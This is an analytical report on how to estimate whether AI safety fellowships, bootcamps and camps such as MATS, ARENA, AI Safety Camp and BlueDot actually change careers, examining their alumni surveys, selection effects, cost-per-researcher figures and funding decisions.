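# Measuring the counterfactual impact of AI safety fellowships and camps

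## What "would they have entered anyway?" asks

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Since 2018, a number of short training programmes have appeared that bring people into the field. They include fellowships, in which newcomers do research under a mentor; bootcamps, which teach technical skills; and camps, where small teams try out a project together. Most run on grants and donations, and their organisers account for the money mainly by counting the alumni who now have jobs in the field.

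Those counts are high. MATS, one of the best-known fellowships, told applicants for its summer 2026 round that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security. Its current website gives 75% for alumni from before 2026. An organiser can truthfully report a number like that and still have changed few careers. People apply to an AI safety fellowship because they already want to work on AI safety, the organisers pick the strongest of them, and many strong, motivated people would have entered the field without help.

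### The programmes

MATS (formerly SERI MATS) places about 120 fellows a round with about 100 mentors, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?*. ARENA is a bootcamp in machine-learning engineering for safety research. AI Safety Camp lets people with a project idea recruit a team, and stresses its reach beyond the usual hubs of London and the San Francisco Bay Area. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, matches part-time "mentees" with mentors. Kairos, a field-building organisation, runs SPAR, and SPAR's *Advice for applying* gives its acceptance rates. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Research Fellowship 2026* brings fellows into the centre's team to work on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a vast scale in the long-term future. BlueDot Impact teaches online courses that introduce people to the field.

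| Programme | Length | Format | Selectivity | Aimed at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10 to 12 weeks, usually with an extension of 6 to 12 months | Mainly in person, Berkeley and London | 126 offers to 2,203 applicants (5.7%), summer 2026 | People with research potential; policy professionals |
| ARENA | 5 weeks, the first optional | In person, London | About 370 applications for 30 places (8%), January 2026 | Technically able people who already know something of AI safety |
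| AI Safety Camp | 3 months | Online project teams | Project leads choose their own team members | Early-career newcomers |
| SPAR | 3 months, 5 to 20 hours a week | Remote, under a mentor | 13% to 33%, rising with the number of projects applied for, autumn 2025 | Undergraduates to professionals, research experience not required |
| Center on Long-Term Risk fellowship | 8 weeks | Own research project within the centre's team | — | People who want to work on reducing s-risks |
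| BlueDot's course | Varies by course | Online reading and group discussion | — | Newcomers to the field |

SPAR has drawn more applicants since then. Kairos reported 6,000 applications for its latest round in 2026, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people. AI Safety Camp reports that one organiser accepted 19 of the 31 project proposals he assessed, which is the closest figure to an acceptance rate for that programme.

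How organisers select applicants matters as much here as how many they reject. ARENA's first criterion is how likely an applicant is to pursue AI safety rather than general AI development, which is close to selecting on the outcome the bootcamp is meant to produce. ARENA's staff describe it as "not a true entry-level" programme. Before the January 2026 round began, participants rated their confidence that technical AI safety was the right career for them at 8.3 out of 10 on average (8.7 at the end), and three of the 29 were AI safety researchers.

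MATS has a milder version of the same tilt. It says it looks for talent that traditional pipelines might overlook. But in the summer 2026 round, research skills made up half of an applicant's score for the largest track, and MATS multiplied that half by 1.0 for people with experience directly relevant to the projects they wanted and by 0.60 for people with distant experience. This is a sensible way to find people who will be productive in twelve weeks, but it also marks down the outsiders whose careers a fellowship would be most likely to change.

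### One person, then a cohort

Take one applicant and one outcome, say whether she works in AI safety three years later (1 if she does, 0 if she doesn't). Write Y(with) for the outcome if she takes part in the programme and Y(without) for the outcome if she doesn't. Then

effect = Y(with) − Y(without)

The programme's counterfactual impact on her is this difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme. It is 1 if the programme brought her in, 0 if it made no difference, and −1 if it put her off a career she would otherwise have had. Nobody observes both outcomes. If she takes part, nobody sees Y(without). She doesn't know it either, although she may be able to guess it better than anyone else.

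For a cohort, average over its members:

placement rate = share who would have entered anyway + average effect

If 80% of a programme's participants enter AI safety, its alumni page will look the same whether 10% or 79% would have done so without it. The programme would be exceptionally effective in the first case and close to useless in the second.

A crude comparison between fellows and people who did not take part also fails to isolate the programme's effect. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 80% of fellows and 40% of all rejected applicants end up in the field, a gap of 40 percentage points. If 70% of the fellows would have entered anyway, the programme caused only 10 of those points. The other 30 are a selection effect, which arises because the programme admitted people who were already likely to succeed.

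"Without the programme" can mean a world in which only this programme is missing or one with no such programmes. A funder deciding on one grant needs to consider the first, in which the other programmes are still open. There are now many of these, and cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) covers research programmes, residencies, policy tracks and courses. Rejected applicants also try again. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants as people they would like to work with, against 6.2% of first-timers. So someone MATS rejects may well be in SPAR by the spring, or in MATS a year later. Each programme's own effect can shrink as the number of programmes grows, even if their combined effect is large.

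The counterfactual impacts of different programmes therefore can't simply be added together. MATS lists Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, among the organisations it credits to its alumni, and AI Safety Camp lists two of Apollo's founders among its own alumni. If Apollo needed both programmes to exist, each programme's counterfactual impact includes all of Apollo, and a funder who adds the two counts it twice. If either programme would have been enough, each programme's counterfactual impact through Apollo is zero, even though Apollo would not exist if neither programme had.

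An evaluator must also decide which outcomes to code as 1. MATS offers fellows mentors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The organisers of AI Safety Camp consider jobs at OpenAI "net negative" and have serious concerns about jobs at the other companies building the most advanced systems. On their view, some placements that would otherwise count as successes should count as negative. No study design can settle that disagreement, but an evaluator can at least define success before looking at the results.

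### Conversion, acceleration and displacement

A programme can change a career in more than one way, and evidence of one kind of change often doesn't show that another occurred.

Conversion means that a person enters AI safety who would not otherwise have entered. To count conversions, an evaluator needs a comparison group: similar people who did not take part, whose outcomes stand in for the missing Y(without). The best comparison group is usually near-miss applicants, whom the organisers rejected but ranked just below those they accepted. SPAR tells rejected applicants that the difference between them and the people accepted can be small, and a small difference would make the comparison more reliable. Where organisers score applicants and admit everyone above a cutoff, an evaluator may be able to use a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just above and just below it.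 Ability and motivation should change only slightly across the cutoff, so a sudden jump in outcomes there probably comes from the programme.

Acceleration means that a person who would have entered anyway enters sooner or better prepared. To measure it, the evaluator needs dates, because a check three years later on who works in the field will miss people who would have entered by then anyway. Ariel Gil, whose work at the AI Standards Lab began as an AI Safety Camp project, guessed in a testimonial for the camp that without it, getting a full-time job in the field would have taken at least a year longer. ARENA reports a smaller gain. Its participants estimated that they would have needed about 9.4 weeks to learn alone what the bootcamp taught in four. If those estimates are right, each participant saved 5.4 weeks, or about three years of study time across all 29. This adds three years of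 safety work only if they all go on to do such work and each starts 5.4 weeks earlier.

Displacement means that an alumnus takes a job that an equally able person would otherwise have filled. The alumnus's career has changed, but the field has gained nothing, at least from that hire. Participants can't tell an evaluator much about this, so the evaluator should ask employers who else was on the shortlist, how much weaker those candidates were, and whether the post would have stayed empty.

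Expected displacement depends on what the field is short of. An extra candidate adds a researcher when organisations have money for posts but can't find people, but mostly changes who gets the job when there are more good candidates than salaries. In its funding appeal for the 2026 camp, AI Safety Camp said that the bottlenecks had shifted to salary funding and the management of organisations. Kairos, writing after money had become easier to find, argued that the biggest gap was in generalists, people who can run projects and organisations, rather than in researchers. Neither organisation is a neutral observer, and neither measured displacement, but both accounts suggest that displacement is a bigger worry for a programme that trains junior researchers than for one that trains managers.

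Displacement can also bias a comparison with rejected applicants. Say a fellow and an applicant who narrowly missed a place on the fellowship are equally good candidates for one job, and the employer picks the fellow because the fellowship looks good on a CV. The comparison then shows one success against none, which looks like a large effect, but the number of people working on AI safety would have been the same without the fellowship.

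Placement rates do not capture two benefits. The first is screening. An employer who hires from a fellowship benefits from a selection process that somebody else paid for, and so saves on the search even if the fellow would have applied anyway. The programme's tendency to pick good people can complicate evaluation, but it is useful to employers. Kairos is building on this with Talent Commons, a database through which organisations can share information, with consent, about programme participants and job applicants. Evaluators could estimate the value of screening by asking hiring managers what it would have cost them to find the same person.

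The other is new organisations. According to MATS, around 10% of alumni have co-founded one. A founder counts as one person in a placement rate, the same as a junior hire, but may have created a dozen jobs for others. Founders don't displace other candidates from a job, though they may take a grant that would have gone to another group.

### An invented cohort of 100

All the numbers in this example are made up. A programme trains 100 fellows. Some years later 80 of them work in AI safety, and 70 of those 80 would have done so anyway. That leaves 10 conversions. If each convert stays for 5 years, the programme has added

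10 × 5 = 50 person-years

of work to the field. Now suppose that 30 of the other 70 started six months sooner than they would have. Acceleration adds

30 × 0.5 = 15 person-years

for a total of 65. Someone who credited the programme with all 80 careers, at the same 5 years each, would have claimed 400.

Displacement reduces this total. If equally able people would otherwise have filled half of the converts' jobs, the 50 person-years fall to 25 and the total to 40. If the same holds for the jobs that the 30 started early, their 15 person-years fall to 7.5 and the total to 32.5.

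The 70 is the number to worry about because it is the only one nobody can look up. A guess about what people would otherwise have done can easily be off by ten points. If the number were 60, conversions would double to 20 and the 50 person-years would become 100, while at 80 there would be no conversions.

Counting person-years also gives every career equal value, which most people who run these programmes don't believe is right. Kairos assumes that a few people account for much of the benefit and concentrates on roughly the top tenth of SPAR's participants. If that is right, the answer for the whole cohort may depend on whether one or two people were among the 10 or the 70.

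### The ladder of evidence

Most of what the programmes publish is self-report, a participant's own estimate of what the programme changed. It usually comes from a survey, so it matters how many people replied. The response rate is the share of people sent the survey who answered it, and when it is low the answers may come mainly from those for whom things went well. Stronger kinds of evidence exist, and each deals with a weakness in the one before:

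1. Self-report: participants guess what they would have done without the programme.
2. Before-and-after tracking: evaluators record skills or jobs at both ends, which shows that something changed but leaves open whether it would have changed anyway.
3. Comparison group: evaluators follow similar people who did not take part, a step the programmes have yet to publish, and the result is only as good as the similarity.
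4. Random assignment: a lottery among qualified applicants decides who gets a place, so that only chance and the programme separate the two groups.

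## What alumni surveys and career tracking show

In 2024 MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four rounds, which ran from winter 2021-22 to summer 2023. Seventy-two people (46%) replied, and 78% of them said they were working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The data is old now and MATS has grown a lot since, but Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, still cited these figures when he defended its record in 2026. He said an updated analysis was in progress.

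### Who replied, and to what question

If 72 people are 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni in all. 78% of 72 is 56 people, which leaves 85 alumni who didn't reply. If none of those 85 worked on alignment, the true share was

56 / 157 ≈ 36%

and if all of them did, it was

(56 + 85) / 157 ≈ 90%

The true figure is probably near the top of that range, because MATS's current figure of 75% for alumni from before 2026 would be hard to reach if the rate for the early rounds had been as low as 36%. There is slight evidence, though, that late repliers differ from prompt ones. Only one of the 72 was working on AI capabilities (making AI systems more powerful), but two more alumni who were doing so first replied in September 2024, too late for the statistics. MATS disclosed these two but left them out of the percentage because other alumni had also replied late, and adding only these two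 would mislead.

The 78% also includes both the 49% who were working or interning on alignment or control and the 29% who were doing alignment research independently. The first group includes people with jobs on safety teams at the big AI companies. Those in the second may have been living on a grant or savings, and an employer hadn't necessarily judged their work worth a salary. One alumnus had been applying for AI safety positions "for years" and was starting to doubt that their counterfactual impact would be good.

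A second 78% figure from the survey is the one that looks like evidence of counterfactual impact. It is the share who said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Only 68% of respondents had published any alignment research, so the 78% must be a share of that group, or about 38 people if each answered once.

This figure concerns papers and blog posts (most commonly posts on LessWrong, a web forum), so it is very weak evidence about careers. Someone who spends ten weeks on a project with a MATS mentor will naturally say that the resulting paper wouldn't exist without MATS, even though she might well have written a different one. A respondent could also honestly tick "possibly" if she thought there was a one in five chance, and MATS did not publish the split between "possibly" and "probably". The same limitation applies to the 24% who said that MATS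 brought a publication forward (14% by one to six months, 10% by more).

MATS asked alumni whether the programme had helped them in finding jobs. Among those who had got past a first interview, only 8% said it had contributed nothing to their progress. About half said it had improved their skills, and 38% said it had given them credentials that employers could recognise. People who would have found a job in the field anyway could have given the same answers. Asking directly about entry into the field tends to produce much lower numbers. In Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, only 4 of 24 respondents called the camp pivotal to their starting alignment research.

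The free-text answers may be the most informative part of the MATS survey, especially those to a question about whether the programme had done any harm. One person wrote that without MATS they likely wouldn't have gone into technical research, and that they were less than 70% sure this was a good thing. This is a self-reported conversion, at least into technical work. Another said that MATS had made them feel they had no place in the AI safety community and had slowed their involvement, though they didn't blame MATS entirely. If that person would otherwise have stayed in the field, MATS had a negative effect on them that a count of successful alumni would not show.

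### What they would have done that winter

MATS put a better question to the 63 scholars of its winter 2023-24 round. At the start of the programme it asked them to complete the sentence "If MATS didn't exist, this winter I would most likely be…". The most common answers were:

- independent alignment research without a mentor (24%)
- a job at a technology company, outside alignment (21%)
- independent alignment research with a mentor (13%)
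- taking classes (13%)

Asking MATS scholars at the start of the programme helps, because they didn't yet know how much they would enjoy it or where it would lead. Up to 37% of them expected to be doing alignment research that winter even without it, or perhaps slightly fewer, since MATS allowed more than one answer.

But MATS's effect on a scholar's winter may differ from its effect on their career. Without the programme, the engineer at a technology company might have moved into alignment by the spring, and the independent researcher who had no mentor might have given up by then. One scholar said they would have done the Astra Fellowship, a rival programme in Berkeley, or a PhD if Astra didn't exist either. For that person, removing MATS alone would have changed much less than removing all the fellowships.

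MATS also surveyed its mentors, and 95% said that time spent on one more scholar would have come at the expense of their own projects. Most mentors are active safety researchers, so a full estimate of counterfactual impact would subtract the research they gave up to mentor, which none of the alumni figures do.

### Would they have come for free?

In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part in MATS without a stipend. Critics see this as a sign of selection, because people who would do a research fellowship unpaid are the most likely to have found their own way into the field.

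This is plausible, but an evaluator should put little weight on the number itself. Willingness to come unpaid is evidence of prior commitment only if it is more common among people who would have entered the field anyway than among those MATS converted, and MATS has not published separate results for the two groups. Converts who credit MATS with their careers would also say, looking back, that they'd have come unpaid. When MATS asked some earlier alumni why they would have accepted so little pay, they mentioned savings, jobs they could return to, and the free housing, food and office space. MATS cautioned that they were answering with hindsight.

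So the 30% may measure commitment, satisfaction or simply who could afford it. MATS could narrow this down by asking applicants, before making offers, what stipend they would need and what they would do if rejected. Even if all of the 30% would have entered anyway, the figure doesn't show what the other 70% would have done.

### Kidd's case for acceleration

Kidd replies that the critics are judging MATS by the wrong goal. He writes that its main aim is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that being the deciding factor in whether someone is hired is secondary, though he says it has been for many alumni. This is why MATS deliberately picks the strongest applicants. He argues that they would presumably go elsewhere if they had a better option, such as going straight into a job.

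That last argument shows that MATS was the best option its fellows had at the time, but not how much better it was than their next best option, which is what we want to measure.

The general point about acceleration is stronger, especially if little time is left. Kidd expects AI that broadly matches human abilities within a few years. If only three years of useful safety work remain, a convert adds at most three years of work, and someone who starts six months early adds a sixth as much. In the invented cohort above, where careers lasted five years, six months was worth a tenth of a conversion. If Kidd is right about the timing, a programme that helps many people start earlier could do more good than one that converts a few.

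The claim that MATS speeds up careers still needs evidence, however. The 24% who published sooner are a start, but that figure covers only the timing of papers. Kidd also cites Jesse Hoogland of the research organisation Timaeus, who says MATS probably brought Timaeus's research agenda forward by more than a year. To test the claim for ordinary fellows, MATS would need to compare when they got their first jobs with when similar people who didn't attend got theirs.

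### BlueDot's 2022 cohort

BlueDot Impact reduced the response-rate problem by looking people up. Its *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* covers a course with 450 applicants, 342 of whom received offers. Staff read the application forms and CVs of all 342 and judged that 18 (5%) were already working on AI safety. In early 2024 they searched LinkedIn, personal websites and blogs for signs of safety work, and also sent out a survey. By then, 123 (36%) were working on AI safety roughly full-time.

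The organisers then divided the 105 extra people by what they had written in their applications. 85 had already wanted to work in AI safety and had at least tentative plans for getting there. The organisers say that the course sped these people up, but don't estimate by how much. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no career plans at all, and the organisers believe that most of them would not be in the field without the course. (The conclusion of their analysis rounds this up to all 20.)

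At £440 a student, the course cost about £150,000. That is £1,400 for each of the 105 added people, or £7,500 for each of the 20 likely conversions. The cost per person therefore varies fivefold depending on which group is credited to the course.

The 20 is a much more credible estimate than the 105, but it is still a guess. Someone who applies for a course on AI alignment already has some interest in the subject, whatever career plans they put on the form. Having no plan is also different from planning to do something else, and students without plans end up in many different fields. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and over the following year AI safety went from a niche concern to a subject that governments worked on, which created new jobs. Some people who had no interest in the field in January 2022 would have become interested by 2024 even without a course.

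Other errors understate the impact. People often abandon tentative plans, so some of the 85 may be conversions that the organisers counted as acceleration. An online search for signs of safety work will also miss people who don't post about their jobs.

The estimate depends heavily on how many participants would have entered the field anyway. The course had 324 participants who were not yet working in the field. For exactly 20 of the 105 to be conversions, about 26% of those 324 would have had to enter without the course. Nobody knows the real percentage, and a change of one percentage point would change the number of conversions by about three.

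| Share of the 324 who would have entered anyway | Conversions | Cost per conversion |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 40 | £3,700 |
| 26% | about 20 | £7,500 |
| 30% | about 8 | £19,000 |

Only the middle row matches BlueDot's estimate, and the other two are hypothetical. A comparison group would make it possible to measure the values in the first column. Jamie Bernardi, who helped run the course, wrote in 2024 that people take such courses because they are already interested, so organisers will "never know the counterfactual". That seems too pessimistic, because 108 people applied for this course and did not receive an offer. They would be an imperfect comparison group, but they applied in the same year and lived through the same boom in AI.

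### ARENA's last-day surveys

Unlike MATS, ARENA gets survey responses from everyone, but it collects them too soon. All 26 people who finished its May-June 2026 round completed one survey before the first day and another on the last day. ARENA reports that six of them had confirmed full-time positions in AI safety, due to start within four months.

Six participants in ARENA's five-week bootcamp had job offers, but all six had received them before it began. The bootcamp may make them better at those jobs, but it can't have caused the offers. ARENA is open about this, and anyone adding up placements across programmes would do well to check when other programmes' participants received their offers. A further six participants were in hiring processes, two of which came about because the participants were at ARENA or in the office that hosts it. ARENA calls these two "counterfactual placements",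 although neither person had a job yet.

Earlier rounds had similar results. In January-February 2026, ARENA reported four people in hiring processes and credited the bootcamp with one of those processes. Across the two 2026 rounds, ARENA claims credit for three hiring processes among 55 people. In the September 2025 round, ARENA counted four participants with confirmed offers "to pursue (or to continue pursuing)" safety work, a phrase that includes people already in the field.

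The figure of three out of 55 probably understates ARENA's effect. Half of the latest cohort were still applying for jobs or planning to, and the results of those applications can't be known on the last day of a bootcamp. A second survey a year later would be far more useful than this one.

ARENA mostly measures participants' confidence in their own skills. Participants rated their competence in reinforcement learning (training an AI system through rewards) at 3.0 out of 10 before the latest round and 6.0 after it, and their competence in testing language models at 3.7 before and 7.3 after. Most thought in hindsight that their first ratings had been about right, but a significant minority said they had underestimated themselves. For those people, the difference between the two ratings exaggerates how much they learned. A short test on the first and last days would avoid this problem.

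The only counterfactual question ARENA asks participants is how long they would have taken to learn the material alone. The latest cohort's average answer was 9.6 weeks, close to the previous round's. The estimates vary a lot by subject. Participants thought the week on reinforcement learning would have taken them 3.3 weeks alone, but the week on testing language models only 1.3.

The question assumes that participants would have studied the material anyway. One participant said that the main benefit wasn't learning faster, but having the structure and motivation "for it to actually happen". If many others feel the same way, the weeks saved are a poor measure of the programme's effect. A better question would be how likely participants would have been to finish the material by a given date without the course. Eighteen of the 26 also said that their career goals had shifted at least partly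 during the course, four of them significantly, but ARENA doesn't report what they shifted from or to.

ML4Good, which runs free eight-day residential bootcamps for people starting out in AI safety, published an impact assessment in 2026 after an audit criticised the field's programmes for disclosing too little. Jack S of ML4Good says the assessment gives a response rate, tries to extrapolate to people who didn't reply, and includes the full cost per outcome. The staff also chose their outcome measures before surveying alumni, which prevents them from picking whichever measure turned out best. They don't have a comparison group yet but aim to have one for their next cohort.

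### The same alumni, counted more than once

ML4Good lists MATS among the places its alumni have gone on to, and MATS counts the same people as its own alumni when they find jobs. Christopher Clay has tried to measure how often people do more than one fellowship, using the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS and several policy programmes. He found that 139 (21.5%) had done more than one. Of the 218 MATS alumni in his data, 33 had done another fellowship before MATS and 15 did one afterwards. He found 13 direct links between MATS and SPAR, 9 between MATS and AI Safety Camp, and 7 between MATS and ARENA.

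The overlap is probably larger than 21.5%, because people tend to leave the less prestigious programmes off their profiles.

Clay also found that about 80% of alumni were working in AI safety, roughly the same as MATS's own figure. He made this estimate quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement of what counts as safety work, and describes it as directional. His sample includes only alumni who mention a fellowship on LinkedIn, perhaps a third to a half of the total, and those who have left AI safety have less reason to mention it.

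If the 80% is nevertheless about right, MATS's placement rate is about average, even though MATS is longer than many of the other large talent programmes and, by Kidd's account, the best funded. That could be because placement depends mostly on who applies, but it could also be because all these programmes work equally well, or because MATS alumni get better jobs within the same broad category. The similarity is therefore only weak evidence of selection. Clay himself lists the share of fellows who would have entered the field anyway as an open question, and says that several fellowship leaders have told him they want the answer.

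SPAR and the Center on Long-Term Risk offer even less evidence. Kairos has described a "shallow retrospective" that covered around 80 people, far fewer than SPAR accepts in a single round. The Center on Long-Term Risk has published no estimate of how many of its fellows would have worked on s-risks without the fellowship. The number could be low, since there are few other ways into such a small field. But people who apply to spend a summer on s-risks have usually thought about them a good deal already, and some might have kept going on their own.

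## The AI Safety Camp assessment and how funders judge programmes

Unlike most programmes, AI Safety Camp paid outsiders to estimate how many people it had brought into the field. Arb Research, a small consultancy, published the result in January 2024. Its evaluators, Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin, looked mainly for conversions. They thought a short camp probably couldn't change how productive someone was over a whole career, but might bring in people who would otherwise have done something else.

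### From 101 participants to eight

Arb studied 101 participants from the camp's fourth, fifth and sixth editions, which all took place online and long enough ago for participants to have published since. Of the 101, 21 (20.8%) had published nothing on AI before the camp and at least one piece afterwards, not counting the camp project or anything that grew out of it. For a more cautious estimate, Arb removed everyone who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left eight (7.9%).

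Arb also ran a survey, but only 24 people answered. Besides the four who called the camp pivotal, eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already going. The four are 17% of those who replied, but the camp had had 249 participants by then, so the response rate was under 10%. If the camp converted none of the people who didn't reply, the rate falls to

4 / 249 ≈ 1.6%

(In another passage Arb mentions five respondents who called the camp pivotal, which would make it 2.0%.)

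Arb trusted the publication search more than the survey and settled on a conversion rate of 5% to 10%, with 70% confidence. Holton wrote that he had expected nearly all participants to be on a path into AI safety already, and that the number of clear counterexamples surprised him. His surprise is some evidence of the camp's effect, since he had no ties to it, but a handful of clear cases would have surprised him whether the true rate was 2% or 10%.

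### What a new researcher costs

Arb assumed that a camp for 100 people costs between $60,000 and $300,000, and divided that cost by the number of conversions. The last row of the table shows the same calculation for the 1.6% floor, which Arb left out of its cost estimates.

| Conversion rate | Cost per new researcher at $60,000 | Cost per new researcher at $300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |
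| 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 1.6% | $37,000 | $187,000 |

Arb's headline figure of $12,000 to $30,000 comes from the two middle estimates, which pair the cheap camp with the low conversion rate and the expensive camp with the high one. The floor on the conversion rate is almost certainly too pessimistic, because it assumes that none of the 225 people who didn't reply was a conversion. But the range from $6,000 to $187,000 fairly reflects how uncertain the estimate is, given the data.

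The budgets are uncertain too. In their plans from that winter, the organisers estimated that a bare-bones camp would cost $58,000, with no stipends and no support for teams once they had started. Combining that budget with Arb's conversion rate assumes that people convert just as often with less help. A full version with stipends would have cost $313,000 for about 160 people. That is $196,000 per 100 participants, or about $25,000 per new researcher at the 7.9% rate.

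Arb found no comparable estimate for MATS, so it compared the camp with grants that pay individuals to retrain for AI safety. Such grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to early-stage projects, averaged $53,000 for a year. Even if every one of these grants produced a researcher who would not otherwise have entered the field, Arb's headline cost per researcher for the camp is lower. Calculated from the floor and the higher budget, the camp's cost per researcher is more than three times the grant average.

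A new researcher also isn't equivalent to one year of an experienced researcher's work. In a discussion after publication, Arb first credited each convert with ten years of good research, which at $30,000 per convert comes to 333 researcher-years per $1 million. Discounting later years by 20% a year and counting only half the converts as scientists cut this to about 75. A three-year delay before useful work begins would halve that figure.

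### How solid are the eight?

The eight look like conversions on paper. But most people with no research experience lack it because they are young, and some of the eight would have started publishing on AI anyway. Arb counted publications on AI in general, so an ordinary machine-learning paper would qualify. But its method misses anyone who went into policy, management or engineering and published nothing. It also excludes experienced AI researchers who switched to safety, who may be the most valuable converts.

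The main problem is that Arb had no comparison group. If 15% of similar people who never attended (an invented figure) also published on AI for the first time over the same years, the camp would account for about 6 of the 21 percentage points in Arb's first count. Following applicants who narrowly missed admission would have provided a real estimate of that figure. The sample of 101 people was also small. Even if Arb classified all eight cases correctly, the result is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 4% to 15%.

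The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment from Arb, whose directors, Yagudin and Gavin Leech, are both alumni of the camp. Arb disclosed this. It also chose Leech as its typical example of the respondents who called the camp pivotal, so one of the four or five most favourable answers in the survey came from a director of the firm running it. His answer may well be accurate, but it matters a lot in a group that small.

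Remmelt Ellen, who organised the camp with Linda Linsefors, called the concern valid and said that Leech had deliberately stood back and put Holton in charge. Linsefors said they had wanted to test their own beliefs and were unlikely to hire Arb again. Critics answered that people rarely say harsh things about anyone who has paid them, even once. The conflict of interest matters more for the judgement calls that turned the count of 21 into eight and then into "5–10%" than for the count itself, which others could check against public records.

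Some readers objected that the camps differed too much in format, leadership and participants for one rate to describe them all. Arb had partly addressed this by studying only three online camps. But funders were deciding whether to pay for the next camp, which would be organised differently from those three.

### The camp that might have been the last

The camp had received grants from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. After FTX collapsed, the organisers froze $255,000 in case its creditors reclaimed the money. The ninth camp had 130 participants on 26 projects, and Ellen and Linsefors ran it as volunteers. While it was under way in early 2024, they warned that it might be the last and asked donors for at least $28,000.

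Oliver Habryka, who assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, recommended against a grant because he was "unexcited about almost all the research directions and research leads" (the camp's name for project leads). He considered funding only the teams he liked, but there were too few of them. He still thought well of the fund's earlier grants to the camp. But he didn't want to predict the next camp's impact from the record of previous ones, because the camp now relied more on its research leads and he found them markedly weaker than in past years.

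Habryka was right to be wary of extrapolating, but his reasons concern the quality of the research, and a weak project can still turn someone into a researcher. Linsefors said that most of the camp's value came from what participants learned, and that she accepted any project with a reasonable plan and limited risk of harm. Habryka's view of the research and Linsefors's view of the camp's value could both be right. Repeating Arb's publication search on the later camps would show whether the new format turns fewer participants into researchers.

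The lack of grants from other funders is weaker evidence, and Open Philanthropy's in particular reveals little about how good the camp was. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, now called Coefficient Giving, had turned down a brief request in early 2023 to replace the FTX money. But the organisers had not applied to its regular programmes, which they thought didn't fit the camp. Ellen also suspected that his public criticism of Open Philanthropy for supporting AI companies had hurt the camp's chances.

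Another critic argued that counting new researchers was the wrong approach, because a few people produce most of the valuable research and the best newcomers now go to MATS. The critic also noted that all but two of the papers on the camp's list dated from 2021 or earlier. Linsefors replied that the list covered only the camp projects, not what alumni wrote later, and that the camp's lower bar lets it catch people MATS overlooks, some of whom go on to MATS.

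The camp's own record suggests that the critic is right about concentration. AI Safety Camp lists 11 projects that went on to raise about $1.4 million in total, and two of them raised 65% of it. Linsefors accepted that a lack of very successful alumni would count heavily against the camp. She said the camp does have some, but she was less sure how far they would have got without it.

Alumni were more confident of the camp's value. One, who works at Apollo Research and gave the camp €5,000, thought there was a good chance that he would never have become a safety researcher without it. Another thought the camp was less useful per person than MATS, but about 50 times cheaper.

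Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, shows how hard it is to assign credit for the most successful alumni. Linsefors cited him as an alumnus with many later publications. Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) includes his account of what mattered most to his career. He mentions people who encouraged him, personal grants and MATS, without which he says Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist". He doesn't mention the camp. It may still have affected him, but a funder who cares mainly about a few exceptional people shouldn't assume that his success is due to the camp.

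### What happened next

AI Safety Camp survived, scheduling a tenth edition for January to April 2025 and an eleventh for the same months of 2026. It was then raising at least $126,000 for a twelfth.

Major funders have also backed AI Safety Camp. Besides the earlier Long-Term Future Fund grants, it had $99,000 left in 2024 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly advises the investor Jaan Tallinn on his donations. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a further $200,000, of which $110,000 was a promise to match other people's donations. Donors had claimed roughly $60,000 of the match by the time of a later appeal.

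In that round, separate panels of evaluators could recommend money for the same organisation. All of the camp's $200,000 came from the three-person Freedom Track, and none from the six-person Main Track. MATS got $289,000 from the Main Track and nothing from the Freedom Track. The difference is striking, although a panel that gave nothing didn't necessarily have a low opinion of the programme, since evaluators may have thought it already had enough money from elsewhere.

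The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whose praise AI Safety Camp puts at the top of its fundraising page, was one of the Freedom Track's three members. With panels this small, a programme's funding can depend on who the judges are.

Formal estimates seem to play a limited part in funding decisions. One Long-Term Future Fund manager guessed in 2023 that its managers did explicit calculations for 5% to 20% of grants. When the fund closed in August 2026, its lead wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that its track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. Relying on judgement may be sensible for small, risky grants, but it means we can learn little from a rejection about how many careers a programme changes.

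### Coefficient Giving's survey

The strongest advocates of these programmes are also among their biggest funders. Bergal works on the Coefficient Giving team that funds MATS, BlueDot and many similar projects. The team gave away over $150 million in 2025. She argues that bringing one person as talented as you into the field can nearly double your lifetime impact. In her experience, programmes and events can have a sizeable effect even when they aren't exceptionally good, which is close to the opposite of Habryka's approach.

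Her main evidence is a 2023 survey in which Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who worked, or seemed likely to work, on global catastrophic risks to name the four biggest influences on their careers. Respondents had no list to choose from, and 60% named at least one programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving was funding.

| Influence | Named by | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
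| 80,000 Hours (career advice) | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| SERI MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AI Safety Fundamentals, online | 5 | 2% |

The survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was only getting started, so few respondents could have attended. MATS's 2% is therefore not a sign that the programme failed, but it can't be used to justify the current budget either.

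Bergal acknowledges the survey's weaknesses. Coefficient Giving found some respondents through organisations that run such programmes, and people may have thought of its grantees because they knew the survey came from Coefficient Giving. She says her team tries to correct for this.

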